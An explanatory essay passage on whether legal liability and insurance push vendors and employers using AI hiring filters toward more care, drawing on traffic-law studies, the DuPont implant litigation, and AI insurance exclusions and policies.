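Road traffic gives some support to the view that liability makes people more careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that no-fault laws limiting drivers' liability increased traffic deaths in American states, although other researchers found no such effect. Drivers risk their own lives in a crash, which should make them careful whatever the law. A vendor of AI hiring tools bears none of the harm itself, so liability might affect it more.

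Liability can also drive away suppliers. In the early 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material for the implants. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily on its defence, and large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that patents for new implants fell sharply, while patents for the materials did not. A company that faced claims over every hiring tool built on its AI model might similarly prohibit the model's use in hiring, which would protect applicants from bad tools but also deprive them of good ones.

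An employer whose insurance premium is fixed has little financial reason to reduce its errors, because the insurer pays for them. If the insurer tests the employer's filter before setting the premium and charges more for a worse one, the employer has a reason to improve it before anyone sues. Insurers struggle to set such prices because they have few past claims to work from. They also fear that one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

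Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their cover. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers sell separate cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than in an initial assessment. These policies give customers a reason to measure performance, much as a limit in a risk register does. However, a hiring filter that penalised career breaks from the first day would not meet the condition for payment, because its performance would not have declined.

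Making the manufacturer pay for an injury has some value even if it doesn't make the manufacturer more careful. A patient with a broken hip needs the money, and the manufacturer can spread the cost across everyone who buys a pump. Liability probably improves conduct most where the harm is visible and one company can prevent it, as with the pump. It works worst for wrongful rejections, which most applicants never discover, so regulators have to look for those errors without waiting for a claim.
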